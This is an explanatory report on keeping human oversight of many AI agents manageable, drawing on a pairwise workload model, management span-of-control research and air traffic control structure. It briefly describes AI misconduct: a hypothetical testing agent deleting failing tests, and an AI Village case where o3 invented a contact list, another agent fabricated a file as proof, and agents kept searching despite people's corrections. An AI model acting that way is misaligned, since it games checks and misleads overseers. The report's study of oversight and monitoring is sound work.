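# Structuring AI agents' interactions so that human oversight workload stays bounded

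## Why does oversight work grow as AI agents multiply?

Human oversight of AI agents is the work of noticing and correcting what those agents do wrong. An agent is an AI system that plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, and reacts to the results over many steps. One person can follow one agent fairly closely. When many agents work at once, the approvals, alarms and disputes that reach people can take more time than those people have. Air traffic management faced a similar problem decades earlier and addressed it partly by dividing the sky into blocks, fixing routes through them and limiting how many aircraft could enter. Whether similar structure can limit the work of overseeing agents depends first on where that work comes from.

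### Agents and the people who oversee them

Most current agents combine a large language model with software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the resulting loop as planning, acting, observing and repeating. This loop separates agents from ordinary programs, whose steps are written before they run. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) emphasises that an agent works out its steps from a goal while it runs. Nobody can therefore inspect all of an agent's behaviour in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly argues that no test suite can list every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, so someone has to judge those actions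 during the work.

A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. They may do this through messages, or just through a folder they both write to. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with companies in mid-2026 that organisations seldom connect their agents on purpose. The agents interact anyway, through shared documents, calendars and code. Programming tools are the exception, since several now start teams of agents by design. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes one such feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a lead agent divides a job among other agents that work in parallel and communicate with each other.

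Suppose a lead agent is asked to add a payment page to an online shop. It assigns the database to one agent, the page to another and the tests to a third. The developer responsible for the result oversees them. She monitors their work by reading plans and changes as they appear. The database agent needs her approval before it runs a command that alters customer records. She settles conflicts, such as when two agents have edited the same configuration file in incompatible ways. If the testing agent starts deleting tests that fail, she intervenes by stopping it and restoring the files.

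An escalation is an event, like the database command, that goes to a person for a decision. A conflict occurs when two agents' actions interfere with each other. Oversight workload is the human time needed per hour to monitor agents, decide escalations and settle conflicts.

Some escalations require more work from a person than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which has one procedure for simply approving or rejecting an action and another in which the person changes the action's parameters or supplies missing context before it runs. The work also depends on the task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that oversight scales worst where a task is easy to perform but hard to verify. For example, a coding agent can produce a plausible change to a payment system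 in a minute, but a person may need an hour to check it.

All this is manageable with a handful of agents. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four coding sessions open in parallel and checks in when needed. Software screens the agents' commands, so he doesn't have to approve each one. Even at this scale, he still reviews work that touches other teams item by item.

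### A two-part model of the workload

In a simple model, oversight work consists of the work each agent causes alone and the work that arises between agents. If each of *n* agents escalates *r* times an hour and a person needs *t* minutes per escalation, the first part takes *r* × *t* × *n* minutes per hour, so it grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Conflicts need two agents. Each of *n* agents can meet *n* − 1 others, and halving the product avoids counting every pair twice, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair conflicts *c* times an hour and a person needs *s* minutes to settle a conflict, the whole workload is

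W(n) = r·t·n + c·s·n(n − 1)/2

If 100 agents each escalate to a human 0.5 times an hour, and each escalation takes 4 minutes, escalations take up 200 minutes of human time an hour. If each pair of agents also conflicts once in a hundred hours, the 4,950 pairs produce 49.5 conflicts an hour, which add 198 minutes at 4 minutes each. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but if they stay fixed as agents are added, escalation time grows in proportion to the number of agents and conflict time grows roughly with the square of that number.

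| Agents | Individual part (min/h) | Pair part (min/h) | Total (min/h) | Overseers working without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.8 | 21.8 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 100 | 49 | 149 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 198 | 398 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 400 | 796 | 1,196 | 19.9 |
| 400 | 800 | 3,192 | 3,992 | 66.5 |

Going from 100 agents to 200 doubles the work from individual agents and quadruples the work from conflicts between pairs, so the total triples. With ten agents, a manager would hardly notice the conflicts, which take under two minutes an hour. A small pilot can therefore badly underestimate the oversight a large deployment will need. The agents in the larger system are no worse, but each has more others to conflict with, so it has about one conflict an hour among 100 agents and two among 200.

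Hiring more overseers handles the work that individual agents create, because one person can take over half the agents and their escalations. But a conflict can involve agents under different overseers. If 20 overseers each take ten of 200 agents, only 900 of the 19,900 pairs have both agents under the same person. If conflicts are equally likely between any two agents, about 95 per cent of them involve two overseers. If both overseers must spend the 4 minutes, the total rises from 1,196 minutes to 1,956, and 20 people are no longer enough.

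The model makes the strong assumption that any agent can collide with any other. Two agents that share no files, accounts or budgets have little to collide over. If each agent in the team of 200 shared resources with only five others, there would be 500 pairs to oversee, and the oversight time due to pairs would fall from 796 minutes to 20. With that limit in place, this time would grow in proportion to the number of agents. The quadratic curve therefore describes an unstructured system, in which nobody has decided which agents may use which resources.

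It remains uncertain how much oversight work in real deployments comes from interactions between pairs of agents. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. That figure doesn't give a failure rate per pair, but it makes the work from pairs hard to dismiss.

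Problems between two agents can also spread to others. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Under the model above, this would count as a few pairwise conflicts of 4 minutes each, which is clearly too low.

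### Earlier counts in management and robotics

Management writers worried about the same growth long before computers. They called the number of subordinates one superior can direct the span of control. V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, tried to give this limit a mathematical basis in a March 1933 paper. Nickols (2011) traces the paper's history in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*. In the reprint, *Relationship in Organization*, Graicunas (1937) argues that managers underestimate their burden because they count only their direct relationship with each subordinate.

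He added two more kinds. Cross relationships run between subordinates, and he counted each in both directions, since what Dick thinks of Harry differs from what Harry thinks of Dick. Group relationships arise when the manager deals with one subordinate in the presence of others. With *n* subordinates there are *n* direct relationships, *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships and *n*(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships, which sum to

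n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

Two subordinates create 6 relationships, four create 44, five create 100 and six create 222. Graicunas concluded that a superior should have at most five subordinates, and probably only four.

The formula overstates the work for three reasons. It counts every possible relationship, even those that take none of the manager's time. It gives a rare meeting of five people the same weight as daily contact with one. It also counts each group once for every member. Graicunas knowingly chose the high figure because he had no way to weight the different kinds of relationship, so he made what he called "the most inclusive assumption". His alternative, which counts every pair and every group once, gives 41 for five subordinates and 78 for six. That count still grows exponentially because it includes every possible group.

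Graicunas also wrote that a superior can control more subordinates when their work does not come into contact. His example was a British general in the First World War whose three infantry brigades had no regular dealings with each other. Entrepreneur's *Span Control* reports that purchasing managers at the retailer Sears, Roebuck could each cope with up to 100 buyers, because every buyer had specific responsibilities. Graicunas's formula gives about 6 × 10^31 relationships for 100 subordinates, but the buyers were manageable because almost none of those relationships needed managing. His argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that interdependence between subordinates can add more to a supervisor's workload than their number does.

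Research on robot teams arrived at a more useful classification. Michael Lewis, of the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues borrowed the idea of computational complexity, which describes how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the resulting notion of command complexity to a 2006 paper by Lewis, Wang and Scerri. It measures how many decisions and actions an operator must take as the number of robots rises. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, distinguish three classes:

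- **Constant effort, O(1).** The operator draws a search area on a map, and any number of robots divide it among themselves.
- **Linear effort, O(n).** The robots work independently and each needs the same attention, as when an operator approves targets or identifies victims in camera images.
- **Faster than linear, O(>n).** The robots depend on each other. When two of them push a box, correcting one disturbs the other, which then needs correcting in turn.

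Overseeing coding agents involves all three patterns. A developer who writes one standing rule for the entire team ("never change the customer database") spends the same effort on five agents as on fifty. The work of approving commands one at a time grows in proportion to the number of agents. The work of reconciling agents' changes to the same code grows faster, and it can cascade as in box-pushing, since each repair may break something that another agent relied on.

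Sycara and Lewis judged control extremely difficult when the operator's effort grows faster than linearly, even with few robots, and focused their research on the other two classes. They note that more operators can handle more robots when the robots are independent, which matches the individual part of the model. Keeping effort constant requires the robots to coordinate by themselves, so their designers settle most of their behaviour beforehand. An operator then finds it hard to steer them towards anything the designers did not foresee. This is a serious drawback for an overseer of agents, because her job is to catch unforeseen behaviour.

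In *Organization Design* (1974), the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith described the options for an overloaded hierarchy. He argued that the less people know about a task beforehand, the more they must decide while doing it, and the more exceptions they refer to managers, whose capacity is limited. An organisation can then reduce its need to process information or increase its capacity to do so. To reduce the need, it can accept some slack, such as longer deadlines or larger stocks, so that small deviations don't force a decision. It can also give each unit a self-contained task and the resources to do it, so that units rarely have to consult each other. To increase capacity, it can invest in information systems that serve the hierarchy, or let people in different units settle matters directly with each other.

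In the two-part model, reducing the need for oversight lowers how often escalations and conflicts occur, or removes pairs altogether. Raising capacity reduces the minutes spent on each event or adds people. Tools that search and summarise agents' activity logs raise capacity, and Reid and colleagues recommend them for reviewers. Putting work in a better order also raises capacity. In simulated search-and-rescue missions, Sycara and Lewis found that operators made fewer false identifications of victims when the interface put the quickest robot repairs first than when it showed faults one at a time in order of arrival. Displaying the entire queue did as well on that measure as putting the quickest repairs first.

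Increasing capacity helps, but quadratic growth in workload eventually outpaces the gains. Halving the time per escalation and conflict cuts the 200-agent team's workload from 1,196 minutes to 598, which is still about 50% more than 100 agents required before the improvement. Air traffic management has used both of Galbraith's options, and its structural methods belong mainly to the first because they keep many decisions from reaching a controller.

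### What "bounded" can mean

Oversight workload is bounded if it stays under a set limit as agents are added. This definition is ambiguous until someone specifies whose workload it covers and over what period.

A bound *per overseer* limits the load on each person. If an organisation puts its agents into groups of 20, gives each group its own overseer, and prevents all conflicts across groups, each overseer has 47.6 minutes of work an hour at the rates above. Going from 200 agents to 400 leaves that load unchanged, but the number of overseers rises from 10 to 20 and the wage bill doubles.

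A bound on the *total* limits the human time that all overseers spend together. This is far more demanding, because the average human time per agent must fall as fast as the number of agents rises. If 100 agents need 398 minutes of oversight an hour, each gets about 4 minutes on average. With 1,000 agents, the same total leaves about 24 seconds each. Groups alone cannot achieve this. Agents must escalate less often as they multiply, or one human decision must cover many agents.

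A bound on the *peak* limits the load in any short period, which hourly averages don't show. If a shared password expires and 100 agents stop within the same minute, 400 minutes of work arrive together. Seven overseers would need almost an hour to clear it, while all other work waited. If this happened once a day, it would add only about 4 per cent to the day's total work. Escalations that arrive together because they share a cause are called correlated escalations, and they can make a design fail even when its average load is manageable.

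Remedies that sound alike can limit different parts of the oversight workload. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations set a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. Adding reviewers protects each person but increases the total workload. Pausing agents holds the total down but leaves work unfinished. Slowing agents spreads out a peak but helps little if the load never drops.

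All three bounds must also require that overseers still catch errors. Otherwise any limit is easy to meet, since a person who approves everything at a glance has very little work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users who face constant prompts stop paying close attention to them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, though this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention because most of the commands are probably harmless.

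The software vendor Hyrax reports that in an Anthropic test, humans caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. Anthropic used these numbers to argue for a product change, and they cover only individual commands, not conflicts between agents. Still, they suggest that asking people more often can make a system less safe, and that reducing human workload need not mean catching fewer errors.

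To check the condition directly, Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation plant known errors among the items awaiting approval and count how many the overseers find under their normal load. For past cases, where the right answer is less obvious, they suggest first giving reviewers ample time to establish it, then comparing the overseers' decisions with it. If the share of errors found falls as agents are added, oversight has weakened as the workload has shrunk.

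## How does air traffic management limit controllers' workload?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft safely apart and traffic moving. Aviation authorities divide the airspace into sectors, which are blocks of sky with fixed sides, a floor and a ceiling. One controller or a small team handles all the traffic in a sector. When a flight crosses into another sector, its controllers transfer responsibility for it to the next sector's controllers in a handoff.

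Air traffic is limited mostly by controllers' workload rather than by lack of space. In *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007) found that high-altitude sectors over the northeastern United States and nearby parts of Canada held 749 aircraft at the busiest moment, or one for every 2,700 cubic nautical miles. The minimum distances between aircraft would allow about one for every 30 cubic nautical miles. Air traffic management has several ways to reduce or limit controllers' workload.

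### What fills a controller's time

Welch and colleagues define workload as the share of time in which a sector's team is busy. Each kind of task adds its frequency multiplied by its duration. With an average of *N* aircraft in the sector, the workload is

G = Gb + τt·N/T + τr·N/P + τc·B·N(N + 1)/Q

The four terms stand for four kinds of work:

- **Background work, Gb,** goes on however many aircraft there are. Controllers set up displays and read weather forecasts.
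- **Handoff work** comes once per aircraft. The team accepts the flight, makes radio contact and reads its flight plan, which takes τt seconds. If each aircraft stays for T seconds, N/T aircraft arrive per second.
- **Recurring work** returns every P seconds for as long as an aircraft stays. Controllers scan the traffic, check that the aircraft is following its route and update its status, which takes τr seconds each time.
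- **Conflict work** arises when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Detecting and resolving a conflict takes τc seconds. Conflicts become more frequent with roughly the square of the number of aircraft, and less frequent as the sector's volume Q grows. B is twice the product of the minimum horizontal distance, the minimum vertical distance and the average speed at which aircraft approach each other.

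The handoff and recurring terms match the individual part of the two-part model of oversight work, and the conflict term matches the part that arises between pairs. Welch and colleagues work through an example of a 10,000-cubic-mile sector that aircraft take 20 minutes to cross. Handoff work takes 15 seconds per aircraft, recurring work 2 seconds every 5 minutes, and each conflict 50 seconds. These values give the following shares of the team's time:

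| Aircraft | Background | Handoff | Recurring | Conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| 12 | 10% | 15% | 8% | 22% | 55% |
| 16 | 10% | 20% | 11% | 38% | 79% |
| 20 | 10% | 25% | 13% | 59% | 107% |

In earlier simulations by D. K. Schmidt, controllers reported that a sector was full when they were busy about 80 per cent of the time. By that standard, this sector can take 16 aircraft.

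In a test on peak traffic in 455 sectors, only ten exceeded the capacity the model predicted. Most sectors had too little traffic to come near their limits, however, which weakens this support for the model. Welch (2015), in *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, later fitted a revised version to 8,922 daily traffic peaks from 2007 and got very different weights for the kinds of work. In an average sector at its capacity of about 17 aircraft, recurring work took roughly five times as much time as either handoffs or conflicts. Conflicts took the most time only in very small sectors. The two versions give fairly similar capacities for an ordinary sector, but the split between kinds of work is much less certain.

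### At the gate: limits on how much traffic may enter

The first limit on controllers' workload applies before the Chicago flight moves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecasts how many aircraft will be in each sector and compares the forecast with a threshold, the Monitor Alert Parameter. From 1995 until early 2019, it based this threshold on the average time aircraft spent in the sector. The FAA's *Section 8. Monitor Alert Parameter* (2014) lists thresholds of 5 aircraft for an average of 3 minutes, 10 for 6 minutes, 15 for 9 minutes, and 18 for 11 minutes or more. Local managers could adjust these by up to three aircraft.

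The threshold rose with crossing time because, for the same number of aircraft in the sector, longer stays mean fewer handoffs per hour, which leaves the team time for more aircraft. Up to the ceiling of 18, all the values allow roughly one aircraft to enter every 36 seconds. But crossing time is a poor measure of the rest of the work. Two sectors with the same crossing time got the same threshold even if aircraft flew level in one and climbed through each other's paths in the other. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) gave this neglect of workload and complexity as a reason for change. The FAA now uses a workload-based model developed with the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation.

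*A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) explains that the system raises an alert for any 15-minute interval in which the forecast exceeds the threshold. Each control centre has a traffic management unit that handles these alerts. Under the FAA's current *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, the unit must look at least an hour ahead, preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours. It analyses each alert and, for red alerts, tells the affected controllers what to expect and recommends a response. The 2014 rules advised acting about an hour beforehand, mainly when the excess would last more than about five minutes.

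Traffic can therefore exceed the threshold, but when it does, people decide whether the sector can cope or whether to add controllers, reroute traffic or delay it. If the same sector sets off alerts at the same time every day, the centre must look for a longer-term fix, such as redrawing the sector or spreading out the traffic.

If thunderstorms close part of the airspace east of Chicago and leave too much traffic for the remaining sectors, the FAA can start an airspace flow programme, which gives every flight a time slot for entering the constrained area. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* describes how it turns slots into departure times. If a Chicago flight scheduled to leave at 17:00 gets a slot at 18:40 and needs an hour to reach the area, it must leave at 17:40 instead. A ground delay programme does the same for flights to a congested airport. The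 aim is to keep aircraft from circling, because controllers would have to keep separating them. In a sudden emergency the FAA can order a ground stop, which keeps all flights of a given kind on the ground, but this is so restrictive that managers must first explore alternatives.

Flow managers can also space out aircraft already in the air. With miles-in-trail spacing, successive aircraft on a route must stay a set number of miles apart. At 450 knots, a spacing of 20 nautical miles lets one aircraft through every 160 seconds. If each takes 20 minutes to cross a sector, the sector contains an average of 7.5 aircraft from that stream at a time. According to the FAA's *Chapter 18. Traffic Management National, Center, and Terminal*, the spacing also leaves gaps for other aircraft to merge into the stream. Where feasible, the FAA now prefers to assign times at which aircraft must cross given points.

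In the workload model, all these measures limit *N*. Suppose the example sector expects 20 aircraft in one period and 12 in the next. Delaying four aircraft from the first period to the second leaves 16 in each. The peak workload falls from 107 per cent to 79, but the average over both periods falls only from 81 per cent to 79. Flow management therefore mainly limits the peak. Controllers still do almost as much work on the delayed aircraft later, and airlines and passengers bear the delay.

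### After take-off: sectors and handoffs

The flight leaves at 17:40 and climbs through its first sectors. Before it reaches each sector boundary, the controller offers the flight electronically to the next sector. The receiving controller accepts it, the first controller tells the pilots which radio frequency to use, and the pilots call the new sector. Each team therefore only has to know about the traffic in and near its own airspace.

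Standing agreements between sectors make handoffs easier. Histon and Hansman (2008), in *Mitigating Complexity in Air Traffic Control*, studied a sector that passes traffic to the controllers around Boston. Its controllers told 83 per cent of these aircraft to cross a named point at 11,000 feet, as the researchers expected from the local procedure. The receiving controllers can therefore plan for an aircraft before it arrives, without negotiating its altitude.

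The shape of a sector also affects its handoff work. Designers often stretch sectors along the main direction of traffic, so that aircraft stay in them longer and each team accepts fewer per hour. In the model by Welch and colleagues, a square sector of 10,000 cubic miles can handle about 13 aircraft, while a sector of the same volume but four times as long as it is wide can handle about 16.

Supervisors can merge neighbouring sectors under one team when traffic is light and split them again when it builds up during the day. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Human-machine collaboration in en-route operations* (2025), a report from a European research project, warns against basing these decisions on aircraft counts alone. A sector with a few aircraft on crossing paths can be harder to manage than one with many aircraft on separate paths.

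Splitting a sector adds controllers, but it also adds handoffs. Take the example sector with 16 aircraft and divide it into two halves with eight aircraft each. If the new boundary cuts across the direction of flight, every aircraft now passes through two sectors and stays half as long in each. If the boundary runs along the direction of flight, most aircraft can stay in one half. The model gives these workloads, as shares of one team's time:

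| Arrangement | Background | Handoff | Recurring | Conflict | Each team | All teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sector | 10% | 20% | 11% | 38% | 79% | 79% |
| Two sectors, boundary across the flow | 20% | 40% | 11% | 41% | 56% | 111% |
| Two sectors, boundary along the flow | 20% | 20% | 11% | 41% | 46% | 91% |

A boundary across the flow makes each team much less busy but raises the total work by about 40 per cent, mostly because of handoffs. The increase may be smaller, since Welch's later estimate of handoff time is much lower. On his figures, if an average full sector were split this way, the added handoffs would take about 6 per cent of a team's time, compared with 20 per cent here.

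Splitting sectors also brings diminishing returns. Each half reaches the 80 per cent limit at just under 11 aircraft, so twice the staff can handle only about a third more traffic. Splitting can limit each team's load only by adding teams, and eventually a sector has too little traffic to divide. The smallest sector that Welch and colleagues examined had a volume of 58 cubic miles and a peak traffic of one aircraft.

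### En route: shared routes, directions and levels

Routes and standing rules reduce the work each aircraft creates, so one team can handle more aircraft. Most of the time, the Chicago flight follows a published route that many other flights use. If traffic on the route flies in one direction, aircraft approach each other slowly or not at all, so conflicts are rarer.

In the workload model, controllers spend less time on conflicts when more aircraft fly the same way. Welch and colleagues give an example in which all aircraft fly at 550 knots, 72 per cent one way and 28 per cent the other. Two aircraft picked at random then fly in opposite directions about 40 per cent of the time, closing at 1,100 knots. Otherwise they do not close at all, so the average closing speed is about 440 knots. If 90 per cent flew the same way, the average would fall to about 200 knots, and conflict work with 16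 aircraft would drop from 38 per cent of the team's time to about 17 per cent. Real aircraft fly at different speeds, so faster ones still catch up with slower ones on a one-way route.

Controllers also separate traffic by height. They normally assign eastbound flights to odd levels, such as 35,000 and 37,000 feet, and westbound flights to even ones, such as 36,000 feet. The Chicago flight can therefore pass above or below oncoming aircraft without anyone having to work out how to keep them apart.

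Histon and Hansman show why this helps by counting the pairs of aircraft that might conflict. Twenty aircraft form 190 such pairs. If ten fly at each of two levels, each level has only 45 pairs, a fall of more than 75 per cent, but a controller responsible for both levels still has 90 pairs to consider, so the total falls by only about half. With five levels and four aircraft on each, the total is 30 pairs. The benefit lasts only while aircraft keep to their levels, since a climbing aircraft may cross several.

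Level flight also reduces recurring work. Controllers check on climbing aircraft and talk to their pilots more often, because they cannot predict exactly how fast an aircraft will climb or when it will level off. Welch estimates that recurring work is 44 per cent higher when every aircraft in a sector changes height by more than 2,000 feet than when none does.

But even a perfect route leaves work for the controller. Welch considers a long, tube-shaped sector in which all aircraft cruise at a constant height. As the tube gets longer, handoffs and conflicts become negligible, but the controller still spends about 2.8 per cent of their time monitoring and managing each aircraft, so the team reaches the 80 per cent limit at 28 aircraft. Routes can remove most of the quadratic growth in workload, but total work still grows in proportion to traffic unless each aircraft needs less attention.

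### Over the ocean: procedural separation

The flight leaves ground radar range east of Newfoundland. Over land, radar shows controllers where each aircraft is, so they can tell a pilot to turn or climb as soon as a conflict develops. This lets them allow aircraft to fly as little as 5 nautical miles apart at the same level. Over the ocean, controllers have traditionally relied on procedural separation, which keeps aircraft apart by rules fixed in advance rather than by having controllers watch and instruct each one.

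Before an aircraft enters oceanic airspace, its crew sends the controllers the time at which it will pass its entry point and the level and speed they want. The controllers compare this with other flights' plans. If two aircraft would follow the same track at the same level too close together in time, the controllers assign one of them a different level, speed or track. They then check position reports against the plan and intervene if an aircraft deviates from it.

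Under procedural separation, controllers settle most conflicts before aircraft enter the airspace, which leaves much less conflict work during the flight. Controllers also have less recurring work, because they check occasional position reports instead of constantly scanning a radar picture. However, aircraft must fly farther apart. For example, a ten-minute gap between aircraft flying at 480 knots is 80 nautical miles, 16 times the radar minimum. Automatic position reports by satellite now allow smaller gaps over much of the North Atlantic.

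It is hard to say how much workload procedural separation saves. Welch removed 248 unusually high traffic counts from his data, which came from oceanic sectors and large sectors around airports. He attributes them to extra staff, speed limits and special airspace designs, so they cannot show the effect of any one factor.

Standing rules must also be clear enough for pilots and controllers to plan around them. The rules for this crossing are in the *North Atlantic Operations and Airspace Manual* (2026), published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. Earlier editions set out a scheme that allocated levels to traffic in each direction. The new edition no longer spells out the scheme, according to OPSGROUP's *New NAT Doc 007 North Atlantic changes from March 2026*, an article for flight crews and dispatchers. OPSGROUP guesses that crews will know less in advance about their levels and that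 controllers will make more level changes during flights. If so, controllers would again make some of the decisions that the scheme had settled beforehand.

The method also depends on accurate times. Controllers use an aircraft's predicted time over each waypoint to keep it separated from the one ahead. OPSGROUP reports growing concern about time accuracy because of jamming and faking of satellite navigation signals. If an aircraft's clock is wrong, the gap between it and the next aircraft may be smaller than the controller believes.

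### Arrival: flows and crossing points instead of single aircraft

Near London the flight rejoins radar-controlled airspace and joins other aircraft bound for the same airport. Approach controllers arrange them in a single stream, tower controllers clear each one to land, and ground controllers direct it to its gate. A controller who tried to track every aircraft against every other would soon be overloaded.

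Histon and Hansman visited control centres and interviewed controllers to find out how they avoid this. They concluded that controllers build simplified mental pictures from the structure of the airspace, such as its routes, procedures and boundaries. They call these simplifications structure-based abstractions and describe four:

- **Standard flows** are streams of aircraft on a common path. If A is safely ahead of B, and B is safely ahead of C, the controller rarely needs to compare A with C. In a stream of ten aircraft, that leaves nine neighbouring pairs to check instead of 45.
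- **Critical points** are places where trouble is likely, such as where two routes merge or cross. The controller estimates when each aircraft will reach the point and makes sure that no two arrive together. A problem about positions all over the sector becomes one about a list of arrival times.
- **Groupings** treat several aircraft as one object, such as all those at one level or a cluster passing the same side of a storm. One plan can then serve the whole group.
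- **Responsibility** tells controllers what they can leave to someone else. For example, they can sometimes ask pilots to keep another aircraft in sight and stay clear of it themselves.

Standard flows also make exceptions easier to spot. One controller told the researchers that standard routes make predicting aircraft positions "infinitely easier". An aircraft that misses a turn stands out from the others that made it, so the controller can concentrate on it.

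The researchers tested part of this idea on 12 graduate students, who watched simulated traffic and reported conflicts. Each student saw three versions, each with 52 aircraft and six conflicts. In the first, two streams crossed at a single point. In the second, one stream crossed the paths of scattered aircraft, so conflicts could occur anywhere along a line. In the third, aircraft flying in both directions were scattered, and conflicts could occur anywhere in a wide area.

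The students spotted conflicts earliest when the streams crossed at a point and latest when conflicts could occur anywhere in the area. They also missed more conflicts and reported more false ones in the area version than in the point version. Half of them said too many aircraft made the area version harder, although all three versions had the same number. The result supports the idea that structure makes traffic easier to understand. It does not show how much more traffic a professional could handle, because the students only had to detect conflicts, and each run lasted about four minutes at 50 times normal speed.

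Histon and Hansman also suggest that controllers rely more on structure as traffic grows. They cite data from Howell and colleagues on how much farther aircraft flew than the shortest path through a control centre's airspace. The average extra distance rose with traffic when centres were quiet, stayed about level between 30 and 70 per cent of their maximum traffic, and rose slightly at higher levels. This is consistent with controllers offering shortcuts when they have time and keeping aircraft on standard routes when they do not. As a rough approximation, Histon and Hansman propose that the difficulty of the work grows with the square of the number of aircraft when controllers compare pairs, but only in proportion to the number when they use the routes. They did not measure either relationship.

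The same distinction between routine and unusual traffic can help decide which flights to automate. The Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany, proposes to give simple flights to an automated system and leave complex ones to controllers. Verkade's *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control* presents a program that sorts flights mainly by how many other flights each is likely to interact with. In a trial, two professional controllers manually moved many flights between the automated system and themselves, and reported little trust in either the sorting or the automation.

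Structure has drawbacks even when it works. Fixed routes can be longer than direct ones and make poor use of the wind. They can also lead controllers to expect an aircraft to follow the usual pattern when it is about to do something else.

The greatest danger comes when the structure fails suddenly. If a thunderstorm closes the arrival route while the Chicago flight is on it, the stream breaks up and controllers may have to compare aircraft pair by pair again. Histon and Hansman warn that this can quickly overwhelm controllers, because the sector may hold far more aircraft than they could manage without the route. Flow managers can hold other flights on the ground, but controllers must still separate those already in the air.

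## How well has restructuring traffic worked in aviation?

The workload model explains why entry limits, sectors and routes should reduce controllers' work. Testing this requires cases in which someone changed the structure or the number of controllers and recorded the results. The largest such case was an emergency in August 1981, when the United States lost most of its air traffic controllers within days.

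### The 1981 strike: half the controllers, three-quarters of the flights

On 3 August 1981, nearly 12,300 members of the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization went on strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. About 875 did, and the government dismissed about 11,400 others. The FAA records that this cut the number of controllers, including trainees, from about 16,375 to about 4,200. About 3,000 supervisors went back to directing traffic, and the armed forces eventually lent about 800 controllers. With the remaining controllers, they made up roughly half the earlier number.

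The FAA first responded by admitting less traffic. Under a plan called Flow Control 50, airlines had to cancel about half their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports. The cuts varied by the hour. Magnuson reported in TIME that August, in *The Skies Grow Friendlier*, that airlines at La Guardia in New York had to drop 27 per cent of flights between 7 and 8 in the morning and 49 per cent in the next hour. At O'Hare in Chicago the cut reached 60 per cent between 7 and 8 in the evening. Each airline chose which of its flights to cancel, so the FAA did not have to rank them.

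Controllers also spaced out the remaining flights. They kept aircraft flying by instruments up to 30 miles apart en route and held others on the ground when the spacing required it. At 450 knots, a 30-mile gap lets one aircraft through about every four minutes. Private flying faced the heaviest restrictions, and aircraft of 12,500 pounds or less could not fly under instrument rules at all. Medical emergencies and essential military flights had priority.

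The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, surveyed 45 control facilities in the first two months. Its report, *Air Traffic Control System*, puts the system's capacity in that period at 75 to 83 per cent of the airlines' earlier schedules. It concludes that the FAA had not compromised any basic control procedure to keep traffic moving.

On these figures, each controller handled about 50 per cent more airline flights than before. Longer hours could explain most of that increase. Magnuson reports that some controllers were working 60-hour weeks. If all 8,000 had done so, and the normal week was 40 hours, they would have worked about 73 per cent of the usual total hours, almost the same as the share of flights handled. At the 48 hours a week that the FAA planned to introduce, they would have worked about 59 per cent.

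Two other factors make it harder to credit the metering. The FAA had believed before the strike that it employed more controllers than it needed, according to *Serious Problems Concerning the Air Traffic Control Work Force* (1986), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress. Controllers also had fewer private flights to handle. Magnuson writes that these normally made up about 44 per cent of their workload and that control centres were accepting about 35 per cent of the earlier volume. That cut alone would have removed more than a quarter of controllers' work, but the GAO put the fall in total traffic at only about 20 per cent, so the true saving was probably smaller.

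Some of the excluded traffic still reached controllers. In a letter to the FAA that October, the NTSB (1981) judged that flow control had generally worked for scheduled flights but that controllers' workload had risen significantly since the end of August. Part of the increase came from pilots flying under visual flight rules, whom the limits did not cover. Some private pilots evaded the limits by labelling their flights as air taxis on their flight plans. The Minneapolis centre counted 5,300 air-taxi operations in August, up from 4,400 in July.

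Many controllers added to the workload by volunteering extra services to pilots or accepting visual traffic at busy airports. The NTSB found signs that they did not realise how much work this made for neighbouring sectors. By 1 September, Denver's tower sometimes handled 94 per cent of its former daily traffic with 60 per cent of its controllers. The NTSB asked the FAA to also limit unscheduled flights and optional services. An entry limit bounds workload only if it covers everything that creates work, including optional services.

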